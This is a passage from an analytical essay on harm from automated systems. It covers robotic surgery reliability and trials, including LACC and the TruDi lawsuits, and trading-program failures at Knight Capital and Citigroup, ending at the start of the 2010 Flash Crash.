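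MAUDE's injury figure of 55 per 100,000 operations, by contrast, seems too high as a measure of harm from malfunctions, because it includes injuries that had nothing to do with one. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. Something malfunctioned in 1.0 per cent of operations, and a malfunction injured the patient in 0.01 per cent, or 10 per 100,000. At that rate, the 3.1 million operations of 2025 would have produced about 310 such injuries. The risk to each patient is low. Whether robotic surgery gives better results overall is a separate question for clinical trials.

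### ROBODOC

Nearly all these figures concern robots that follow a surgeon's hands. ROBODOC, first used on a patient in 1992, cut bone by itself. The surgeon planned a hip implant on a scan, fixed the patient's leg in place and started the machine, which milled a cavity in the thigh bone to fit the implant. The robot could cut in the right place only while the scan was aligned with the bone, so it had to stop if the leg shifted.

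German hospitals used ROBODOC on thousands of patients in the 1990s. Many later complained of damaged muscles and a lasting limp, and some sued. Such injuries can occur without a malfunction. A robot can mill the bone exactly as planned while the patient loses muscle to make room for the cutter, and a log of machine errors would not record that injury.

Later hip robots have had more ordinary failures. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 MAUDE reports from 2017 to 2021, describing 546 events. Hardware failures during surgery accounted for 56 per cent of the events.

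### TruDi

If TruDi shows the wrong position, a surgeon who trusts it may put an instrument in the wrong place, even though the device moves nothing itself. Navigation devices of this kind match a scan of the patient's head to the head on the operating table, then show the tip of the instrument as a marker on the scan. An error of a few millimetres can be dangerous because the sinuses lie close to the brain and to the carotid arteries that supply it.

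The device had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. According to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

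Those later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases the device allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022, eight months after Acclarent announced the AI features, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both patients allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this and says it only distributed the device. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or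 its AI and any alleged injury. The cases were still open in February 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* is typical of how people read these numbers. Reports did rise from eight to at least 100, a factor of 12.5. But the failure rate rose only if operations grew by less than that, and Reuters gives no count of TruDi operations. Suppose, to invent some figures, that surgeons had used the device 10,000 times before the change:

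| Operations after the change (invented) | Reports per 100,000 before | Reports per 100,000 after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | 500 | About six times higher |
| 125,000 | 80 | 80 | None |
| 250,000 | 80 | 40 | Halved |

The later period is also longer, about four years against three. A 12.5-fold increase in use would be a lot for a device already on the market, so the rate may well have risen. Even if it did, the AI would not be the only possible cause. Lawsuits prompt people to report, as publicity apparently did for the da Vinci in 2013, and new users may have been less practised or taken on harder cases.

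The type of fault alleged also makes it less certain that the AI was responsible. Acclarent says the AI labels anatomy and plots routes, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which the device was already tracking before 2021. The new software could have disturbed the old function, which is roughly what the lawsuits allege, but no one can tell from the reports whether it did. The standard codes for device problems don't help either, because they put AI and ordinary programs in one category, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains.

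To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each version of the software, and logs that show an instrument's position according to the device and its actual position. They could then compare the same surgeons' results before and after the update. Until then, the reports justify only an investigation of the device.

Fernihough's suit makes a different accusation, that the surgeon warned Acclarent of unresolved problems and that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology to sell it sooner. Reuters could not verify either claim because a court order keeps the supporting material from the public. If the claims are true, TruDi is a poor example of premise 1, since the company would have known about the weakness before any patient did.

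## How long did it take to learn how robotic surgery affects patients?

For one operation, the removal of the womb in women with early cervical cancer, learning this took about twelve years. American surgeons began adopting a keyhole version, mostly done with robots, in 2006. In the first large trial to compare keyhole with open surgery, reported in 2018, more women died after the keyhole version. This harm can occur without a malfunction, as can the muscle damage that ROBODOC patients complained of. When a cancer returns three years after surgery, the hospital has no obvious reason to file an adverse event report.

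### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

In a radical hysterectomy, the surgeon removes the womb, the cervix, the tissue around them and the upper part of the vagina. Surgeons traditionally did this through a long cut in the abdomen. The keyhole version, first described in 1992, is difficult with hand-held instruments. *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial* (Salehi and Falconer, 2025) reports that keyhole surgery for gynaecological cancers became common only after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for gynaecology in 2005.

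Keyhole surgery then spread quickly. Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018), in *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*, cite an increase in the keyhole share of radical hysterectomies in the United States from 1.8 per cent in 2006 to 31.1 per cent in 2010. In their own data for 2010 to 2013, about half of the operations were keyhole, and surgeons used a robot in 80 per cent of those.

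Surgeons had reasons to expect good results. Trials had found that patients with cancers of the womb lining, bowel and stomach survived about as long after keyhole surgery as after open surgery. In cervical cancer, many small studies had reported less bleeding and shorter hospital stays, but they could not settle whether patients survived as long. One of the largest followed 526 women and recorded only 23 deaths. The difference between the two kinds of surgery was not statistically significant, but the best estimate was a 46 per cent higher risk of death after keyhole surgery, with a range from 40 per cent lower to more than three times as high.

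### The LACC trial

The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial began in June 2008. Researchers at 33 centres worldwide randomly assigned women to open or keyhole surgery. They measured disease-free survival, the share of women who had neither relapsed nor died of the cancer, and hoped to show that after 4.5 years it was at most 7.2 percentage points lower with keyhole surgery than with open surgery.

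Recruitment for the LACC trial took twice as long as planned. In June 2017, the trial's safety committee stopped it because of an imbalance in deaths, after 631 of the planned 740 women had joined (*Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*). *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) reported the first results, and *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) reported the final ones after every woman's follow-up was complete.

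| LACC results | Keyhole (319 women) | Open (312 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years, 2018 report | 86.0% | 96.5% |
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years, final report | 85.0% | 96% |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| Recurrences, final report | 37 | 11 |
| Deaths from any cause, final report | 28 | 10 |

In the final results, keyhole surgery led to about one more relapse or death from the cancer for every nine women. The first report had overstated the effect on deaths, as often happens when trials stop early. It put the risk of death at six times that of open surgery, compared with 2.7 times in the final report.

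Salehi and Falconer accept that open surgery should be the standard for now, but they think it unreasonable to discard an established technique because of 48 recurrences. Falconer leads one of the trials meant to check the result. Having so few recurrences does make the size of the effect uncertain. The final estimate is that keyhole surgery multiplied the risk of relapse or death from the cancer by 3.9. The plausible range is 2.0 to 7.6, so even the lowest figure is a doubling of the risk.

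They also note that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres, which could mean that a few hospitals had unskilled surgeons. This clustering is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 34 recurrences fell at random on 33 centres of equal size, only about 21 centres would have any, and fewer if some centres treated many more women than others. The trial's organisers also checked surgeons' skill in keyhole surgery, asking for about ten earlier operations and video evidence, but did not check their skill in open surgery.

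### Was the robot responsible?

Surgeons used a robot in only 15.6 per cent of the keyhole operations in the LACC trial, operating on about 45 women. At the keyhole group's overall rate, six or seven of them would have relapsed, too few to tell whether the robot was better or worse than hand-held instruments. Intuitive correctly made this point in its reply to a 2019 FDA warning about robotic cancer surgery.

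Melamed's team studied far more robotic surgery patients. They used a national cancer registry to follow 2,461 women, 978 of whom had robotic surgery. Women who had keyhole surgery tended to be richer and to have smaller tumours, so a plain comparison would have made keyhole surgery look safer than it was. The researchers therefore gave more weight to women whose treatment was unusual for someone with their characteristics, until the two groups matched on everything the registry recorded. After four years, 9.1 per cent of the keyhole group had died, against 5.3 per cent of the open group.

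Compared with open surgery, the risk of death was 61 per cent higher after robotic keyhole surgery and 50 per cent higher after keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish, so using a robot appears to have neither increased nor reduced the harm of keyhole surgery. The robot's particular effect was to make a difficult operation easy enough for many more surgeons to offer.

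If keyhole surgery caused the whole difference, about 47 of the 1,225 women who had it in this study died within four years because of the choice of method. A registry study can't prove that, since the groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Melamed and colleagues therefore checked a second set of registries. Four-year survival after radical hysterectomy was stable there from 2000 to 2006, then fell by 0.8 per cent a year as keyhole surgery spread. Some other change in treatment could have caused the fall, but the researchers knew of none, and both findings agree with a randomised trial.

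In *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, the European societies for gynaecological endoscopy and robotic surgery objected that other studies had found no difference in recurrence. The harm may also depend on the size of the tumour. *Minimally invasive versus open surgery* found that survival was equally good after either method among 6,230 women with the earliest, mostly microscopic tumours. Intuitive pointed out that the bad results in LACC were concentrated in women with tumours over 2 cm. But *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* cites a later review in which women with tumours under 2 cm also did worse after keyhole surgery, so it may be safe only for those with microscopic disease.

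There is evidence of the harm, but nobody has established how it comes about. The device used to move the womb during keyhole surgery might spread tumour cells, or cells might escape when the surgeon cuts the cervix free. Surgeons might also remove less of the surrounding tissue. Inexperience is another possible cause. *Learning Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy* cites a study in which one experienced team got equally good results with both methods.

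### The FDA's warning

On 28 February 2019, four months after the LACC results appeared, the FDA cautioned patients and doctors about robotic surgery for cancer. The agency said it had not authorised any robot specifically to prevent or treat cancer, so nobody had established how long patients survived after robotic surgery compared with traditional surgery. It cited poor outcomes in the scientific literature, including a report on cervical cancer, and only "a small number" of adverse event reports.

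The FDA's warning confused many surgeons, because the agency had cleared robots for hysterectomy and for removing the prostate or part of the bowel, all common operations in people with cancer. The FDA then answered questions about the warning, and Moffitt's *FDA Clarifies Recent Warnings for Robotic Surgeries* (2019) reproduces those answers. The clearances stood, but they relied on 30 days of follow-up. The FDA had not assessed cancer recurrence or long-term survival, and it repeated this in *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021).

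Nobody could have found the problem with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer by following patients for only thirty days. In Melamed's study, one woman died around the time of keyhole surgery and three around the time of open surgery. The LACC researchers found no difference in complications between the two operations over six months.

Practice changed quickly once the evidence existed, though not completely. *Controversies and Advances* cites a study of several institutions in which the share of operations done by keyhole surgery fell from 65 to 30 per cent after LACC. *Surgical Deescalation Within Gynecologic Oncology* reports wider American figures, covering cervical cancers of every stage, in which the share fell from a peak of 69.7 per cent in 2017 to 49.9 per cent in 2020.

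### The trials that test the robot itself

Two newer trials compare robotic surgery alone with open surgery for cervical cancer. Surgeons in both may not use the device that moves the womb. The European trial, Robot-assisted Approach to Cervical Cancer (RACC), randomly assigned 900 women, and its first results appeared in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet, the university whose hospital coordinates the trial, reports fewer complications during robotic operations but no better recovery afterwards in *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026).

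Origo's *Valóban jobban járnak a betegek a robotműtéttel?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, lists complications during 5.7 per cent of robotic operations and 10 per cent of open ones. Most of that difference came from less serious events. Within 30 days, 33.4 per cent of the robotic group and 34.8 per cent of the open group had some complication. Serious complications, readmissions and repeat operations were about equally common in both groups.

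RACC's researchers are still following patients to find out how many relapse, which is the trial's main question. *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes the North American trial, which will compare disease-free survival after three years in a planned 840 women. If RACC shows that the robot is safe when surgeons avoid the device and have enough practice, LACC's result will look like a fault in technique that surgeons could correct, but women treated between 2006 and 2018 would still have run the risk before anyone had measured it.

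Salehi and Falconer explain that such trials are difficult to time. If researchers start early, few surgeons have mastered the new method, and a bad result may only reflect their inexperience. If they wait, surgeons and patients come to regard the method as standard, and patients who want it refuse to be assigned a treatment at random. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, and it helps explain why LACC recruited for nine years without reaching its target.

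### Operations in which the robot did as well or better

The results in other cancers are more favourable. The ROLARR trial, run in ten countries, compared the robot with hand-held keyhole instruments in rectal cancer (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion to Open Laparotomy*). The REAL trial made the same comparison at 11 Chinese hospitals (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer*). The British iROC trial compared robotic with open removal of the bladder for cancer (Catto, Khetrapal and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy With Intracorporeal Urinary Diversion vs Open Radical Cystectomy*).

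| Trial | Patients | Main measure | Robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLARR | 471 | Surgeon had to switch to open surgery | 8.1% | 12.2% (keyhole by hand) |
| REAL | 1,171 | Cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years | 1.6% | 4.0% (keyhole by hand) |
| iROC | 338 | Median days alive and out of hospital, of the first 90 | 82 | 80 (open) |

ROLARR was inconclusive. Its results were consistent with anything from the robot cutting the odds of switching by about two-thirds to raising them by about a fifth. Many of its surgeons had done more of these operations by hand than by robot, which may have hidden an advantage of the robot.

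REAL is the best evidence in the robot's favour. For every 42 patients who had robotic surgery, about one fewer had a recurrence in or near the pelvis. Disease-free survival after three years was also higher, at 87.2 per cent compared with 83.4 per cent. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) describes a smaller Korean trial that followed 295 patients with low rectal cancer for five years. About 92 per cent of each group survived. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction, so it doesn't contradict REAL.

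In iROC, the gain of about two days was statistically significant but modest. Patients who had robotic surgery also had fewer blood clots (1.9 against 8.3 per cent) and fewer wound problems (5.6 against 16.0 per cent). Rates of recurrence and death were similar in the two groups after a median of about 18 months.

The results of a hysterectomy can depend on the type of cancer. Finnish researchers randomly assigned 101 women with low-grade cancer of the womb lining to robotic or hand-held keyhole surgery between 2010 and 2013. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Robotic-assisted laparoscopy increases endometrial cancer survival rates*, slightly more women survived in the robotic group, but their cancers were no less likely to progress. With so few patients, the difference in survival may be due to chance.

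Evidence therefore came late for the benefits of robotic surgery as well as the harm. The REAL trial reported its main result 25 years after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for general keyhole surgery. If the result holds elsewhere, many patients with rectal cancer had the worse operation in the meantime because nobody had measured the difference.

### Injuries to the bile duct

None of these trials was large enough to find a serious injury that happens to a few patients in a thousand. In gallbladder removal, the injury surgeons fear most is a cut to the main bile duct, which can require major surgery to repair. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) looked for this injury in the records of 1,026,088 patients who had the operation from 2010 to 2019. All were insured by Medicare, the American programme mainly for people over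 65. The share of these operations done with a robot rose from 0.1 to 5.2 per cent over that period.

Within a year, 0.7 per cent of the robotic patients needed such a repair, compared with 0.2 per cent of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery. That is one extra injury for every 200 patients. Overall complications within 30 days did not differ significantly.

Critics of the study raise two objections. The first is that surgeons may choose the robot for difficult gallbladders, which are more likely to lead to injury with any instrument. To test this, the researchers used differences in when regions adopted the robot. Where and when a patient fell ill affected the chance of having robotic surgery, but should have had little to do with how inflamed the gallbladder was. In this comparison, the gap in injury rates narrowed to 0.4 per cent with the robot against 0.2 per cent without it. Patient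 selection may explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The second objection is that many surgeons were still learning to use the robot. The regional comparison can't remove this effect, because a region that has just adopted robots has many beginners. If inexperience is the cause, the excess should shrink as surgeons practise, and the robot may eventually be as safe as the older method. Even so, some early patients would have been injured when they could have had an operation their surgeons already knew well.

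### How many operations it takes to find a rare harm

If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations, the chance that *n* operations in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3 divided by *n*.

| Operations without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
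|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

SRT-H's eight successes on pig gallbladders are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of almost a third. All 30 patients in the American trial of Johnson & Johnson's Ottava robot could do well even if the true failure rate were nearly 10 per cent. The calculation also assumes each operation carries the same risk. If researchers pick the easiest patients or the best surgeons, the failure rate in ordinary hospitals could be higher still.

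Robotic breast removal is a current example. HealthDay's *Robotic Nipple-Sparing Mastectomy Safe, Effective in Early Breast Cancer* (2026) reports a trial with 37 women in each group, in which no cancers had returned. With so few women, the true recurrence rate in either group over the follow-up period could still be as high as about 8 per cent. The article gives results only up to six months, and breast cancer can return years later. Three women had serious complications after robotic surgery, compared with eight in the other group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

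Comparing two methods takes many more patients than testing one, because the older method causes some injuries too. If the true rates of bile duct injury were 0.2 per cent by hand and 0.7 per cent by robot, a trial would need about 2,800 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the robot's rate were 0.4 per cent, the trial would need about 11,700 in each. At those rates, a trial the size of REAL would have, on average, about one injury in the group operated on by hand and two in the robot group.

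Surgeons now use the da Vinci about 8,500 times a day, so there are enough patients to study. Someone has to record what happens to them for years afterwards, and in 2021 the FDA recommended registries for this but did not require them.

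## How can one firm's trading program fail?

A trading program can do most of its damage in under an hour, and the firm usually knows how much it lost within a day or two, but establishing the cause takes longer. The day after its failure of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital blamed an installation of trading software, in a statement quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). The full explanation came more than fourteen months later, in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

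### Knight Capital's router

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems was a router, a program that split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller ones (child orders) and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight changed the router so that its customers could take part. Gandel (2012) noted in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* that the exchange intended the programme partly to take business from Knight. The SEC had approved the programme only four weeks before it was due to open. Knight may have felt pressure to be ready on the first day, but the SEC did not blame haste, and part of the fault had been in place for seven years.

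The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When it was in use, Power Peg counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because nobody was using it.

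In 2012 Knight meant to replace Power Peg with new code. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that determines which function the router runs. A "yes" sent the order to the exchange's new programme if the server had the new code, but still started Power Peg if the server had the old code.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check.

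At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending emails to staff that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. A simplified example shows why it didn't stop. Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router buys 100 at a time:

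| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Left to buy, if the count works | Left to buy, if the count stays at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 0, so the router stops | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | | 300 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | | 300 |

The part of the code that sent orders worked correctly, since a program that still has 300 shares to buy should send another order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

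In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, or 19,000 for each customer order.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. One of their attempted fixes was to undo the latest change, often a sensible response to a new fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This brought Power Peg back on those servers too, and they began to flood the market as the eighth had done. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

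### Who paid for it

When the orders stopped, Knight had long positions in 80 companies, holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It also had short positions in 74 others, having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and had to buy back. Closing these positions was expensive because prices tend to fall back once heavy buying stops and recover once heavy selling stops. Knight had to sell the shares it held for less than it had paid, and buy back the shares it had shorted for more than it had sold them for.

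Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the two positions. Popper (2012) put the loss at about $10 million a minute, using Knight's first estimate of $440 million. The per-minute figure is an average over the 45 minutes, since Knight only learned the full loss when it closed the positions.

Knight's own shares lost 75 per cent of their value in two days, according to *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012). *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that the company lost $764.3 million that quarter, including a $143 million charge for its weaker brand and competitive position. Within a year, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

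Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. Some people who traded that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones, but the SEC gave no total for either group. Premise 2 has some truth here, since these investors had no say in how Knight ran its router, but nobody has published how much they lost.

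### The rule was already in force

Knight had limits, but they couldn't stop an order. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the router, and the positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount. The main risk screen showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the opening but couldn't quickly tell why, because it also held positions from other sources. Knight did have an automatic price check, but it didn't cover any of the 212 orders, because they had all arrived before the opening for the opening auction.

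The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had described almost exactly this failure two years earlier. It gave the hypothetical example of a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 repeat orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 each, and staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The report also listed real incidents, including one in September 2008 in which Google's shares reportedly fell by as much as 93 per cent after one firm sent a stream of erroneous orders to an exchange.

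That document introduced the market access rule, which requires brokers to have pre-trade controls that block erroneous orders. Brokers had to comply with the first parts in July 2011 and the rest by the end of November 2011. Knight's failure came eight months after the second deadline.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

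Premise 3 therefore doesn't fit this case, because regulators had foreseen the problem and written a rule against it. Premise 1 fits only in a narrow sense. Nobody at Knight realised that Power Peg had lost its count, but the industry knew that a program could repeat its orders. SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million penalty against Knight was the first under the regulators' rule. Critics could fairly argue from this that the rule had not been enforced, but weak enforcement is a different problem from outdated law.

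### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup, a much bigger firm, made a simpler mistake on the morning of 2 May 2022. A trader at its London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the screen created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the bank's two British regulators.

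The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down, so the field the trader looked at used a price of −1 instead of the real price. It showed −58,000,000, and the trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

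| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the selling program | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

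The selling program worked as designed, which probably saved the bank a great deal of money. It was meant to spread the sales over the whole day, so in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, it sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with this fall, but selling on that scale very likely contributed to it.

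The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank's other British regulator. The second team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one.

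A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The PRA's share was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

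### Ordinary errors and ignored warnings

Missing a server and entering a number in the wrong box are mistakes people make in any office. Knight's failure also partly resembles Perrow's normal accidents, because a dormant fault, a reused flag, an incomplete installation and a mistaken repair combined faster than staff could follow. But the SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure.

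Both firms had warnings in time, and more warnings would probably not have helped. Knight's were routine emails that staff did not usually read. Citigroup's traders were used to dismissing theirs. In November 2020 a London trader dismissed a pop-up that pointed to a real problem, a faulty software change, and explained that traders saw that pop-up frequently. Three months earlier, the bank's own auditors had reported that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's controls since 2018. The bank fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified, but not the one that mattered on 2 May.

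An alert can also disappear along with the control that produces it. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in its router because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off the check for duplicate orders at the same time, and no one noticed for four months. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single client order. It had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff cancelled them about half an hour later. The monitoring staff had seen nothing because the disabled check was the one that would have notified them. The exchange spotted the problem. The failure closely resembled Knight's nine years earlier, which Citigroup had good reason to know about.

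A hard limit is more dependable because it works even when no one understands what has gone wrong. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. At that pace, an automatic firm-wide cap of, say, $500 million would have stopped the router in under four minutes, whatever the fault in its code. A firm can therefore limit the damage from a fault it has not foreseen, which weakens the argument from ignorance for failures of this kind.

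The limit also has to be tight enough to stop erroneous orders. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the share's price moved too far. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. On the day of that error, the control suspended only eight orders. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists firms that set no reasonable limits on orders or set them at unreasonable levels.

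## How do many trading programs together cause a crash?

Investigators traced the losses at Knight Capital and Citigroup to mistakes inside each firm. A market can also crash while every program in it does what its owner intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, explains this "Flash Crash" without relying on a faulty program.

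Trading programs follow rules that are sensible as long as everyone else behaves as usual. An investor selling a large holding may match its pace to the volume of trading, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. A high-frequency firm limits how much it holds to reduce its losses if the price falls. A market maker's program stops when prices move strangely, in case the data are wrong. All of these rules depend on somebody else continuing to buy. A firm can't discover the problem by testing its own program, because it doesn't have the other firms' programs.

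### Selling at 9 per cent of volume

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times report quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the company had last sold on this scale, its staff placed some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and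 time. The first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

The weakness of this rule is that volume includes trades in which one fast trader sells another what it bought a second earlier. Suppose 10,000 contracts a minute are changing hands, so the program sells 900. If the firms that buy them start reselling to each other, volume might rise to 40,000:

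| Minute (invented figures) | Contracts traded | Program sells (9% of the previous minute) | Program's share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 900 | 2.25% |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 9% |

In the third minute the program sells four times as much, though no new buyer has arrived.

Whether this feedback dies out depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose other traders would exchange 10,000 contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The program's sales then settle at 900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute, which is about 1,640 if *m* is 5 and 9,000 if *m* is 10. If *m* is 12 or more, sales grow every minute until the program has sold everything or somebody halts trading.

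Real traders don't resell at a constant rate, but the fund's program did sell faster as volume rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at more than twice that pace, while prices were recovering. Heavy selling alone can't explain the crash, because the market absorbed the faster selling once there were enough buyers.

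### The buyers leave

High-frequency traders were probably among the first to buy what the fund was selling. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers, and the price of the E-mini fell about 3 per cent.

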